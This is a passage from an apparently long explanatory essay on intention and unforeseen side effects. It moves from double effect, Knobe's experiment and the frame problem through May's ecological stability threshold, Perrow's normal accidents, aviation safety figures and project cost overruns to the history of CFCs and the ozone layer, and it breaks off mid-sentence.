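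The pilots appear most often in debates about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means can be worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Di Nucci objects in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the story does not specify what the pilots believe. If they agree about what would help to win the war, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children at all, and this unwarranted choice may make him worse. Di Nucci's objection is to the moral doctrine, so Bratman's description of how the two men plan could still be correct.

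The distinction also doesn't excuse people from thinking about side effects. In a pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour President Truman, Anscombe condemned the atomic bombings as murder because they killed the innocent as a means to an end. She accepted that careful attacks on military targets are not necessarily murder, even though they will also kill innocent people, but added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder".

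Criminal law draws a similar line. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, reviews the English concept of *oblique intent*, which covers side effects the defendant knew were virtually certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but a jury may still find that he intended their deaths. Legal writers make an exception for a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing the fall will cause grievous injury, because his purpose is to save the child from worse.

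### What people call intentional

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested how people outside philosophy and law use the word "intentionally". He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one version he adds that it will also harm the environment, and in the other that it will help it. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

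Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Yet the chairman's aim, knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories. Knobe found a similar gap, 77 per cent against 30, with a story about a lieutenant who orders his men to take a hill without caring whether this moves them into or out of the line of fire.

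The result has held up unusually well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological studies in many countries, gave the chairman story to nearly 8,000 people. It asked for a rating instead of a yes or no, and found an even larger difference than Knobe's.

Researchers still disagree about the reason. Knobe concluded that people's moral judgements influence what they count as intentional. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested in 2004 that people may say "intentionally" mainly to express blame, because saying that the chairman harmed the environment unintentionally would sound like excusing him. Either way, the experiment supports the encyclopedia entry's conclusion about the paid pumper as a description of how people talk. So when a company truthfully calls a foreseen harm "unintended", most listeners may still say the company caused it on purpose.

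### Which consequences an intention carries with it

Bratman's pilots show that a person need not intend everything she foresees. But a rational person must intend some of the consequences of what she intends. Someone who intends to fly to Rome and to take her son with her, for example, should also intend that both of them get there. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, tried to state exactly which consequences a rational person must intend.

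They set aside cases of ignorance, such as a vegan who does not intend to avoid cysteine because he does not know what it is. Their harder cases involve someone who knows that two results always come together but intends only one. In one example, an imaginary monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. A citizen who intends to pay her taxes knows that paying them and funding the ceremonies amount to the same thing. But she may not intend to fund the ceremonies, since she has no control over how the monarch spends the money.

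In another case, a railway clerk sells tickets for trains from two platforms, each with one train an hour. Each of the 48 daily services has its own code, and a customer asks for a ticket by its code. The clerk knows that this train leaves platform 2 at 13:00, but he is only trying to take the right ticket from the pile. He intends to sell the ticket with that code, and has no intention about the platform or the time.

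In the authors' logic, an agent intends a result α when two conditions hold. The result must be true in every situation that would fulfil her intention, and it must help to solve the problem she is trying to solve. In symbols, *R*(*w*) is the set of situations that would fulfil the intention she has in situation *w*, [α] is the set in which α is true, *f*(*w*) is the problem she is working on, and *s*(α) is the set of problems that α at least partly solves:

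she intends α in *w* if and only if *R*(*w*) ⊆ [α] and *f*(*w*) ∈ *s*(α)

The 13:00 departure meets the first condition, because any sale of the right ticket is a sale of a 13:00 ticket, but it fails the second, because the departure time was not part of the clerk's problem. If the customer had asked for an early-afternoon train, it would have been, and the clerk would have intended it. The logic is called *hyperintensional* because it can distinguish two statements that are true in exactly the same situations, which the standard model of knowledge in the previous section could not do.

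The answer is exact, but it depends on *s*, which whoever applies the logic has to supply, so somebody must already have decided which results help to solve which problems. The clerk could also state the platform and the time if asked. Like Bratman's theory, the logic describes how narrow an aim can be, but an agent with a narrow aim may still have thought of everything.

### The frame problem

The argument that deliberate agents also overlook things depends on how they find the effects worth thinking about, and it came from computer science. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic so that a program could work out what its actions would do. They found that describing what an action changes does not establish what it leaves unchanged. In their example, a man looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that he could make the call, they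 had to add that he still has a telephone after looking up the number. With *m* facts and *n* actions, a programmer might have to write *m* × *n* statements of this kind. A household robot with 1,000 facts and 100 actions would need up to 100,000, because most actions leave most facts unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *frame problem*.

Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless an action changes them. Raymond Reiter published a well-known version in 1991. But someone still has to list what each action changes, including its side effects.

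The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw a larger problem behind the logical one. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) he told a story about three robots. The first, R1, learned that its spare battery was in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery was on a wagon, so R1 found the key and worked out that pulling the wagon out of the room would bring the battery out too. It did this before the bomb went off, but the bomb was also on the wagon. R1 knew the bomb was there, but had not concluded that it would come along.

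The designers then built R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its plans as well as the intended results. In the same room, it considered pulling out the wagon, and the bomb exploded while the robot was still deducing the effects. It had just proved that the colour of the walls would not change and was starting a proof about how many times the wheels would turn.

Their last robot, R2D1, could tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The designers found it sitting outside the room, doing nothing. When they shouted at it to act, it answered that it was busy ignoring thousands of implications. It kept adding each irrelevant implication it found to a list of those to ignore, until the bomb exploded again.

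R1 failed because it had not considered a fact it already had. R1D1 tried to consider everything and ran out of time. R2D1 also ran out of time, because it had to examine each implication before it could label it irrelevant. To save its battery, a robot would have to leave most implications unexamined, without first checking that they were safe to ignore. The manufacturer faced the same difficulty in deciding whether to hire the consultant, although the constraint there was the bill rather than a bomb.

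Hayes complained that philosophers had attached the name of a technical problem to a much vaguer one. His complaint about the name is fair, but Dennett's problem is real whatever it is called. People mostly cope with it. Almost anyone would notice the bomb on the wagon, because bombs frighten us and we have pulled loaded things before. Such experience helps less with a new technology, where the dangerous item may look no more alarming than the colour of the walls.

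### Is all deliberate action myopic?

The pumper does nothing wrong in ignoring his shadow, and R1D1 should have ignored the colour of the walls, because neither is relevant to the action. If every omission were like these, it would be true that all deliberate action leaves something out, but it wouldn't matter. The claim worth testing is that every deliberate action leaves out something relevant.

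This claim is probably false if it allows no exceptions. A computer can check every possible game of noughts and crosses, since there are fewer than 363,000, so it can choose a move without overlooking anything relevant to winning. A defender of the claim can reply that playing at all has effects outside the game, such as making somebody late for dinner. That is true of most games, and it is why Savage's small worlds are small. But a woman who moves a cup from one side of her desk to the other may well have left out nothing that matters, even though she has not checked.

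Aiming at the best outcome overall would not cure myopia. Some philosophers would object that an agent could have this aim, and then every good or bad effect would bear on what she is trying to do. *What have I done?* disputes that human action has this structure. Its example is Sir Thomas More, who resisted Henry VIII knowing that he would probably leave his wife without a husband and his children without a father. In the paper's view, his wife would still have been wrong to protest that he, rather than the king, was depriving them. Even if someone could have such an aim, she might take the job with the long commute because it is the best one overall, and the commute would still be only something she puts up with. The wider aim also makes more facts relevant without giving her more time to examine them. A farmer who only wants to water his beans has few things to get right. If he wants the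 best outcome for everyone, he has to think about the aquifer, the neighbours and the price of beans abroad, and he will leave out far more that matters by his own standard.

The objection from an ideal reasoner is harder to answer. Such a reasoner would deduce every implication at once, as R1D1 could not, and would have no use for Bratman's filter. It could still overlook consequences, because it could not deduce from the facts about one well how many wells the neighbours have dug. But a reasoner that also had every fact and every concept would overlook nothing. Its actions would still have unintended effects, as Strategic Bomber's do, but it would have weighed them all. Myopia therefore follows from the nature of intention only when combined with limits on knowledge and time, which every real agent has.

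The claim that survives these objections is that such agents cannot examine every consequence of what they do. Nor can they show that the consequences they skipped were unimportant without examining them or trusting a rule they have not fully tested. This is true of both the woman with the cup and the farmer with the pump. She is very likely right that she missed nothing important, because almost nothing depends on where the cup stands. The farmer has much less reason for confidence, because hundreds of other people use the water his well draws on.

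## How side effects multiply with the number of parts (1962 to 1984)

### Counting possible interactions

A farmer with the only well in a valley would have few consequences to overlook. He would have more if his neighbours had wells too, as would anyone whose action is one part among many. Counting the pairs of parts gives a first idea of how fast the possible interactions grow. In a system of *n* parts, each part can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

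Parts can also combine in larger groups. Each of the *n* parts is either in a group or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups. One of these is empty and *n* contain a single part, which leaves 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more parts.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 200 | 19,900 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

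Someone who tested one pair an hour would need about two and a half working years to test every pair in a system of 100 parts. Testing every group of parts would take about 40 trillion years, even for a computer that tested a billion groups a second.

These pairs are only possible interactions. A car's radio and its rear bumper form a pair, but neither affects the other. Some interactions are helpful, as when a seat belt holds the driver in the right place for the airbag. Predicting harm from the number of pairs requires an assumption about how many of them do damage. If one pair in 1,000 does damage, however large the system is, then 100 parts have about five harmful pairs and 200 parts have about 20, so doubling the parts quadruples the harm. But if each part can affect only six neighbours, 100 parts have 300 links and 200 parts have 600. If the same share of links is harmful at both sizes,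 doubling the parts only doubles the harm.

Counting pairs can also miss a danger altogether. The 600 wells in the invented valley form 179,700 pairs, but the aquifer drains only when more than 500 wells pump together. An inspector who tested every pair would therefore have declared the valley safe.

### Systems made of modules

In most real systems, not every part is connected to every other. Herbert Simon (1962) discussed this in a lecture, *The Architecture of Complexity*. He roughly defined a complex system as one with many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way", and argued that such systems usually consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own. He called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

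His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature has evened out across the whole building. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperature. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the long-run changes.

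This structure greatly reduces what a person has to consider. If 100 parts are all connected to one another, they have 4,950 links. If they are divided into ten modules of ten, each module has 45 internal links, for a total of 450. Connecting the modules only as wholes, with one link for each pair of modules, adds 45, which brings the total to 495. Ten such systems, joined in the same way, would have 1,000 parts and 4,995 links, compared with 499,500 if every part were connected to every other. With modules nested inside modules, the number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts.

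Modules also limit the damage when something goes wrong. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each had 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rang, Tempus had to put down his unfinished watch, and it fell to pieces. Hora built stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he lost only the one he was working on when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time a part is added, Tempus will finish only about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that a watch would take Tempus about 4,000 times as long as it took Hora, but an exact calculation gives a figure closer to 2,000.

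Simon used the story to explain why modular systems are so common in nature. Complex things evolve much faster if they can pass through stable intermediate stages, so the ones we see tend to have formed that way. But he also noted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, so a new machine won't necessarily have this structure just because it is common in nature.

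Even in a building like Simon's, some heat leaks through the walls between rooms. A tenant who turned on a heater and checked the next room an hour later would conclude that the heater had no effect there. Near-decomposability makes it reasonable to ignore the other rooms for an afternoon, but the tenant could easily go on ignoring them for a week, which is long enough for the heat to reach them.

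### May's threshold

A heater in one cubicle can warm a closed building by only a limited amount, but in other systems a disturbance may grow as it passes from part to part. Ecologists in the 1950s generally thought that complexity protected against this, since an animal with many kinds of prey can survive the loss of one. In 1972, the ecologist Robert May used mathematics to argue that complexity makes disturbances more likely to grow in systems whose parts interact at random.

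May considered a community of species in balance and asked what happens after a small disturbance, such as a slight fall in the number of rabbits. The community is *stable* if the disturbance dies away and unstable if it grows. His answer depends on three quantities. *S* is the number of species. *C*, the *connectance*, is the probability that any two species affect each other directly. σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths, and so measures how strongly one species typically affects another. Each species left to itself would return to its normal level, and May set the rate of this return at 1. He found that a large community is almost certainly stable when

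σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when σ√(*SC*) is greater than 1.

Roughly, the square root appears because each species is affected by about *SC* others. These effects are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel out, and their typical total grows only with the square root of their number. When that total exceeds the species' own tendency to return to normal, disturbances can grow.

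With *C* = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, for example, a community of 100 species has a value of 0.95 and should be stable. With 200 species the value is 1.34, and the community should be unstable. The change comes at about 111 species. May showed that this change is very sharp in large systems, so a system near the limit might become unstable with little warning as parts are added.

The result depends on several assumptions. May drew the interactions at random, with an average of zero, and gave every species the same tendency to recover. His criterion describes small disturbances near a balance, but many natural populations are rarely near one. Instability is also not necessarily harmful, since a disturbed community might lose species but might also settle into another balance that people like better.

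The most important assumption here is that *C* and σ stay the same as *S* grows. If each species affects only ten others, whatever the community's size, then *C* falls as *S* rises, and *SC* stays at about ten. With σ = 0.3, σ√(*SC*) is then about 0.95 for a community of 100 species or a million. Under May's criterion, therefore, adding parts threatens stability only where it gives each part more connections or stronger ones.

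May also saw that the arrangement of connections affects stability. Using earlier computer experiments by Gardner and Ashby, he worked out that communities of 12 species with 15 per cent connectance would almost never be stable. If all the connections fell within three separate blocks of four species, however, about 35 per cent of communities would be stable. Later work gives weaker support for the benefit of such blocks, or modules. According to *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), Grilli and colleagues found that modules had a moderate stabilising effect when they were similar in size and the average interaction was negative. The opposite arrangement, with most interactions running between groups, was usually highly destabilising.

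### Patterns of interaction

Real species don't interact at random. A fox benefits from rabbits, while rabbits suffer from foxes. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out what such patterns do to May's threshold. When the two effects in every pair have opposite signs, as with predators and prey, the threshold becomes much easier to meet. When both effects have the same sign, because the two species help each other or compete, it becomes harder. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, then with *C* = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 their formulas give these limits:

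| Interactions | Condition for stability | Largest stable community |
|---|---|---|
| Random | σ√(*SC*) < 1 | 111 species |
| Opposite signs in each pair | σ√(*SC*) × (1 − 2/π) < 1 | 841 species |
| Same sign in each pair | σ√(*SC*) × (1 + 2/π) < 1 | 41 species |

The difference comes from feedback. An increase in rabbits feeds more foxes, which then eat the extra rabbits. But if two species compete, a fall in one lets the other grow, which pushes the first down further. Allesina and Tang tested the formulas on thousands of artificial communities. With σ = 0.5, the formulas predicted limits of 40, 302 and 14 species, and the communities were stable at least half the time up to 50, 314 and 17 species.

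Communities in which every species helps the others it meets are among the least stable in this model. The effects all push in the same direction, so they no longer cancel out, and the destabilising force grows almost in proportion to the number of species, *S*, rather than √*S*. Doubling *S* then roughly doubles the force instead of increasing it by 41 per cent.

Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, used a method that goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov instead of random matrices. It divides each pair of effects into an exchange and an imbalance. If a predator gains 0.3 from its prey and the prey loses 0.2, the exchange is half the sum, 0.25, and the imbalance is half the difference, 0.05. In the simplest version of the stability test, exchanges cannot destabilise the system, however large they are. Imbalances can, but only if together they outweigh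 the self-regulation of the weakest species. A system in which every exchange balances exactly would therefore be stable at any size. A system that fails this simple test may still be stable.

Field data also count against a general law that larger systems are less stable. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, analysed models of 116 real food webs and found that stability had no relationship with the number of species, the connectance or the strength of interactions. They then shuffled the webs to remove features that random webs lack, such as the pattern of many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When they replaced this pattern with a normal distribution, more complex webs were again less stable, and complexity statistically accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in stability.

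This conflicts with Allesina and Tang's mathematics, in which weak interactions make predator–prey systems less stable. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that weak interactions had a strong effect in their webs because the webs were small, with only 6 to 54 species, while the theory describes very large systems. They also had no measurements of how strongly each species limits itself, which may matter a great deal.

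The sample also includes only food webs that still exist, because communities that fell apart left none to model. This limits what we can infer from it about technology. The data show that large systems can be stable, but not that a newly assembled one is likely to be.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The classic case of a machine's parts combining in an unexpected way is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left valves closed on their pipes, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. When the light went out, the operators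 thought the valve had closed.

Cooling water was now escaping through the open valve. But steam in the system pushed water up into the tank where the operators read the level, so the reactor seemed to have too much water. They had learned in training never to let the tank overfill, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone who had just arrived realised what was wrong. By then, the core was overheating and much of it would melt.

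The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident. He developed his explanation in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and in the book *Normal accidents* (1984). In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he counted four failures, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of them on its own. Perrow called this type of accident a *system accident* because it results from several failures interacting in a way nobody anticipated.

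He argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that the system has feedback loops, components that serve several purposes at once, and instruments that show its condition only indirectly. In a linear system, by contrast, a fault affects little beyond the next step. The second property is *tight coupling*, which means that processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack. When a system has both properties, its operators have little time to work out faults that are hard to understand.

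| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning inevitable but not frequent. If such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he wanted society to abandon the system, scale it back sharply or redesign it completely.

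The number of parts is not one of Perrow's two properties. An assembly line can have thousands of parts and remain linear, while a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another adds an interaction with little extra equipment. Size still mattered to him, partly because of economics. In his account, American power companies enlarged a small, safe navy reactor design to an unsafe size because large plants produced cheaper electricity.

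Perrow's later examples show the limits of the theory. He accepted that the explosions of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl reactor, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands, were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. He also noticed that combinations of circumstances can prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one, so a larger number of possible combinations does not make the fatal one likely. The American government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal's, but none occurred with the same combination of wind, crowded housing and lack of warning.

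### High reliability, and safety as a property of the whole

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied examples such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. Staff in these organisations know the technology extremely well, look constantly for small failures and learn from them. In an emergency, the people closest to the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. The researchers concluded that the right habits and attitudes could prevent even system accidents.

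In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. One case was a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs that crashed near Thule, in Greenland, in 1968. Its crew had been monitoring the radar station there so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. This safety measure had put nuclear weapons near the station, where an explosion could have looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan found Perrow's theory more convincing. He added that organisations have limited powers of reasoning, as Simon had argued, and that groups within them often have reasons to hide mistakes instead of learning from them.

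But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, pointed out that Sagan's near misses could be read as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked, since no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. They also criticised Perrow for classifying whole industries when designs within an industry differ. For example, his chart places spacecraft among the tightly coupled systems, though their designers prefer loose coupling. Perrow had admitted that he might have judged some systems complex because he knew they had accidents, in which case those accidents cannot confirm his theory. He later cited a study of petrochemical plants that measured complexity and coupling more carefully and supported his theory.

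The high-reliability studies have a similar weakness. They covered only organisations with good records, so they could not show that organisations with worse records lacked the same habits. Leveson and colleagues argued that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. The technology also changed slowly, which gave people time to understand it, an advantage that companies dependent on innovation do not have.

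Leveson and colleagues mainly argue that safety is a property of the whole system. A component is *reliable* if it does what its specification requires. A system is *safe* if it causes no unacceptable loss, and it can be unsafe even when every component is reliable. The Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, deployed its landing legs during its descent in 1999. The movement produced brief signals, as the engineers expected. The software treated them as a sign that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. No part had failed, but the designers had missed this interaction between the legs and the software.

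A duplicate component helps when a single part breaks at random, but it can also add complexity, as Perrow feared safety devices would. Duplication would not have helped the lander, because a second copy of the software would have made the same mistake. Leveson and colleagues recommend removing hazards or unnecessary links instead, which can make a system both simpler and safer.

It also limits how much the person on the spot can do. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing, because sending the plane round again is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing for good reasons may fly into the path of a plane taking off. The pilot cannot know this from the cockpit, so somebody responsible for the whole airport has to keep the two paths apart.

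### What happened to flying

Aviation has an unusually long record for checking these theories. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems, and airliners have since become more complicated, with far more software. He acknowledged that accident rates had fallen, but predicted around the turn of the century that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis".

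Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published figures in 2024 for the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight. There was one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977, one for every 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk per boarding fell by a factor of about 39 while annual passenger numbers grew more than tenfold.

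Perrow's monthly catastrophes have not happened either. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, when 244 people on board died across about 40 million flights. The death toll varies a lot from year to year because one crash can account for most of it. An Air India crash in June 2025 killed 241 people on board, almost as many as all the fatal accidents of 2024.

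A more complex technology need not have a higher accident rate, as these figures show. They do not show that complexity is harmless, because aviation changed in many other ways at the same time. Investigators examined every major crash, and manufacturers and airlines corrected the faults the investigators found. Unexpected interactions still occurred, even in the safest period in the series. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor led new software to push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died. Engineers seem to have removed dangerous interactions faster than they added new ones, but they learned about some of them only from fatal crashes.

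The series also covers only accidents. It leaves out noise, carbon emissions and the spread of disease by travellers, which are better examples of effects that grow when more people use a technology that works.

### Large projects and their budgets

Construction budgets allow a more direct comparison between small and large projects. If a project costs more than its planners expected, they must have left something out, at least from the published forecast. In 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects worth about 90 billion dollars. They measured *cost overrun*, the percentage by which the actual cost exceeded the forecast at the time of the decision to build.

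If a 10 million dollar road and a 1 billion dollar road both cost 20 per cent more than planned, the overruns are 2 million and 200 million dollars, exactly in proportion to size. Overruns grow faster than projects only if the percentage rises with size. The researchers found such a rise for bridges and tunnels, but not for roads or railways. Across all the projects together, they did not find that bigger ones had larger percentage overruns.

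Project length was more clearly related to cost overruns. Each additional year between the decision to build and the start of operation was associated with an overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher. A ten-year project would therefore have an expected overrun about 23 points higher than a five-year one. Prices, laws and governments have more time to change during a long project. But the problems that raise costs may also cause delays, as when a builder hits unexpected rock.

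Cost overrun is an imperfect measure of unintended effects. It captures surprises that the builder has to pay for, such as bad ground or a redesign. If a tunnel drains a village's wells and the villagers get no compensation, that damage adds nothing to the overrun. Some overruns also come from costs that were hidden, not overlooked. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had argued two years earlier that promoters often deliberately understate costs to win approval. Finally, a project's price is not a reliable guide to its number of parts, since a long, simple road may cost more than a short, intricate bridge.

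### What each growth law assumes

The counts, models and records support several different laws for how harm grows with the number of parts. When a system grows from 100 parts to 200, the change in harm depends on more than the number of parts.

| Change from 100 parts to 200 | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Harm roughly doubles | Each part affects a fixed number of others, or the parts form nested modules, and a fixed share of the links is harmful |
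| Harm quadruples | Any two parts can interact, and a fixed share of the pairs is harmful |
| Harm increases about 10³⁰ times | Every group of parts can have an effect of its own, and a fixed share of the groups is harmful |
| Disturbances die away at first, then grow once the system crosses a threshold | The parts interact at random, and connectance and typical strength do not fall as the system grows |
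| Accidents per use become rarer | Designers remove dangerous interactions faster than they add them |

The third row is the least believable. It would require groups of 50 parts to cause damage that no smaller group within them could, and about as often as pairs do. The valley has one effect of this kind, with one simple cause, rather than a separate effect for every group of 501 wells. Quadrupling is plausible for things that can all come into contact, such as the chemicals on an unsorted shelf. It is probably too pessimistic for most engineered systems, because designers put things in separate rooms, sectors and pipes.

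If a fixed share of pairs is useful, the number of useful pairs quadruples too, so even the second row does not imply that harms outgrow benefits. Harms would outgrow benefits only if the harmful share rose. It might rise because designers choose the useful links but have to search for the dangerous ones, so a system that outgrows their ability to search accumulates dangers they would otherwise have removed. This search can fail even when engineers have the complete design, as it did with the lander. It can also succeed, as in aviation, at least where the same kind of machine flies millions of times and investigators recover the wreckage.

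## How side effects change as a technology spreads (1962 to 2020)

### Four patterns of growth

Building the same machine many times gives engineers more chances to find its faults, as the history of aviation suggests, but it also multiplies any effect they have missed. In the formulas below, the total harm *H* depends on the number of copies *N* and on how their effects combine.

In the simplest pattern, total harm *H* grows in proportion to the number of copies *N*, so *H* = *aN*, where *a* is the harm from a single copy. If every car puts the same amount of lead into the air, a million cars emit a million times as much as one. Measuring one car is then enough to predict the total, provided someone thinks to measure the lead.

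Other effects begin only past a threshold. If *N*₀ is the number of copies the surroundings can absorb, there is no harm up to *N*₀, and beyond it *H* = *b*(*N* − *N*₀), where *b* is the harm from each extra copy. In the invented valley, *N*₀ is 500 wells and *b* is 10,000 cubic metres a year. Doubling the wells from 250 to 500 does not deplete the store, but doubling them from 600 to 1,200 raises the yearly loss from 1 million cubic metres to 7 million, so the store lasts less than three years instead of 20. Small additions raise the loss by the largest percentage just above the threshold. For example, adding six wells to 600 increases the number of wells by 1 per cent but the loss by 6 per cent.

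Neither a trial with 50 wells nor one with 500 would have shown a loss. Fifty years of safe pumping would prove little about the effect of more wells if the valley had fewer than 500 all that time.

Copies can also interact. If ships cross a strait at random, the number of close encounters rises with the number of pairs of ships, so twice the traffic means about four times the encounters. Separate shipping lanes reduce these encounters, much as modules reduce interactions inside a machine. Copies also interact when they fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A single crashed computer would have delayed few passengers, because staff could have used the one next to it.

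Finally, people may change their behaviour because a technology has become common. When only one household in a village has a car, the village shop stays open. Once most households have cars, they shop in town, the village shop closes, and households without cars are worse off than when nobody could drive. The harm per car, *a*, now depends on how many cars there are. No test of the car could reveal this, because the harm comes from a change in where people shop.

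The Consilience Project, a publisher of essays on technology and society, claims that side effects have greater consequences as a technology's power and reach increase. All four patterns fit that claim, but depending on the pattern, doubling the number of copies might double the harm, quadruple it, increase it sevenfold or leave it at zero.

### CFCs, from refrigerators to the ozone hole

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928, the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors looked for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. They chose one of the *chlorofluorocarbons*, or CFCs, which are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley demonstrated both properties by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle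 with it.

CFCs looked safe because they hardly react with anything, so they don't burn or poison people. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Scientists in 1928 knew about the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and in the 1930s chemists were studying in the laboratory how chlorine and light break down ozone. Someone could have asked whether the chlorine in a refrigerator might reach the ozone layer, but nobody could have answered, because no instrument could detect such tiny traces of a gas in the air and scientists knew little about how air moves between the lower and upper atmosphere. CFCs also seemed likely to be used in modest amounts and to stay inside refrigerators.

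World production of the two main CFCs was about 5,000 tonnes in 1940, 41,000 in 1950, 150,000 in 1960 and more than 800,000 in 1974. After 1950 it doubled roughly every five and a half years. Much of this growth came from spray cans, which were not what Midgley had developed CFCs for and which accounted for at least half of all use by the early 1970s. A spray can releases all its gas as it is used, whereas a refrigerator holds its gas for years.

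The British scientist James Lovelock had by then invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs in ordinary air. On a voyage to the Antarctic in 1971 and 1972, he found one of them everywhere he measured, in amounts suggesting that nearly all the gas ever released was still in the air. There was now evidence that the gas was accumulating, but Lovelock described it in his 1973 paper as "no conceivable hazard" because the concentrations were far too low to harm anyone who breathed them.

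Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, asked what would eventually happen to the gas. Their answer appeared in the journal *Nature* in 1974. With nothing to destroy it lower down, the gas drifts upwards over several decades. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which then attacks ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

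In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. In the second, it gives that oxygen atom to a free one, which leaves the chlorine able to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction stops it. The argument also implied that the damage would continue for decades after the last release.

After 1974, people could foresee the kind of harm CFCs might do, but its size was very uncertain. In 1976 the United States National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost. Its estimate rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, so someone who followed only the latest estimates would have worried less in 1984 than in 1979. The American government and a few others banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other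 uses continued.

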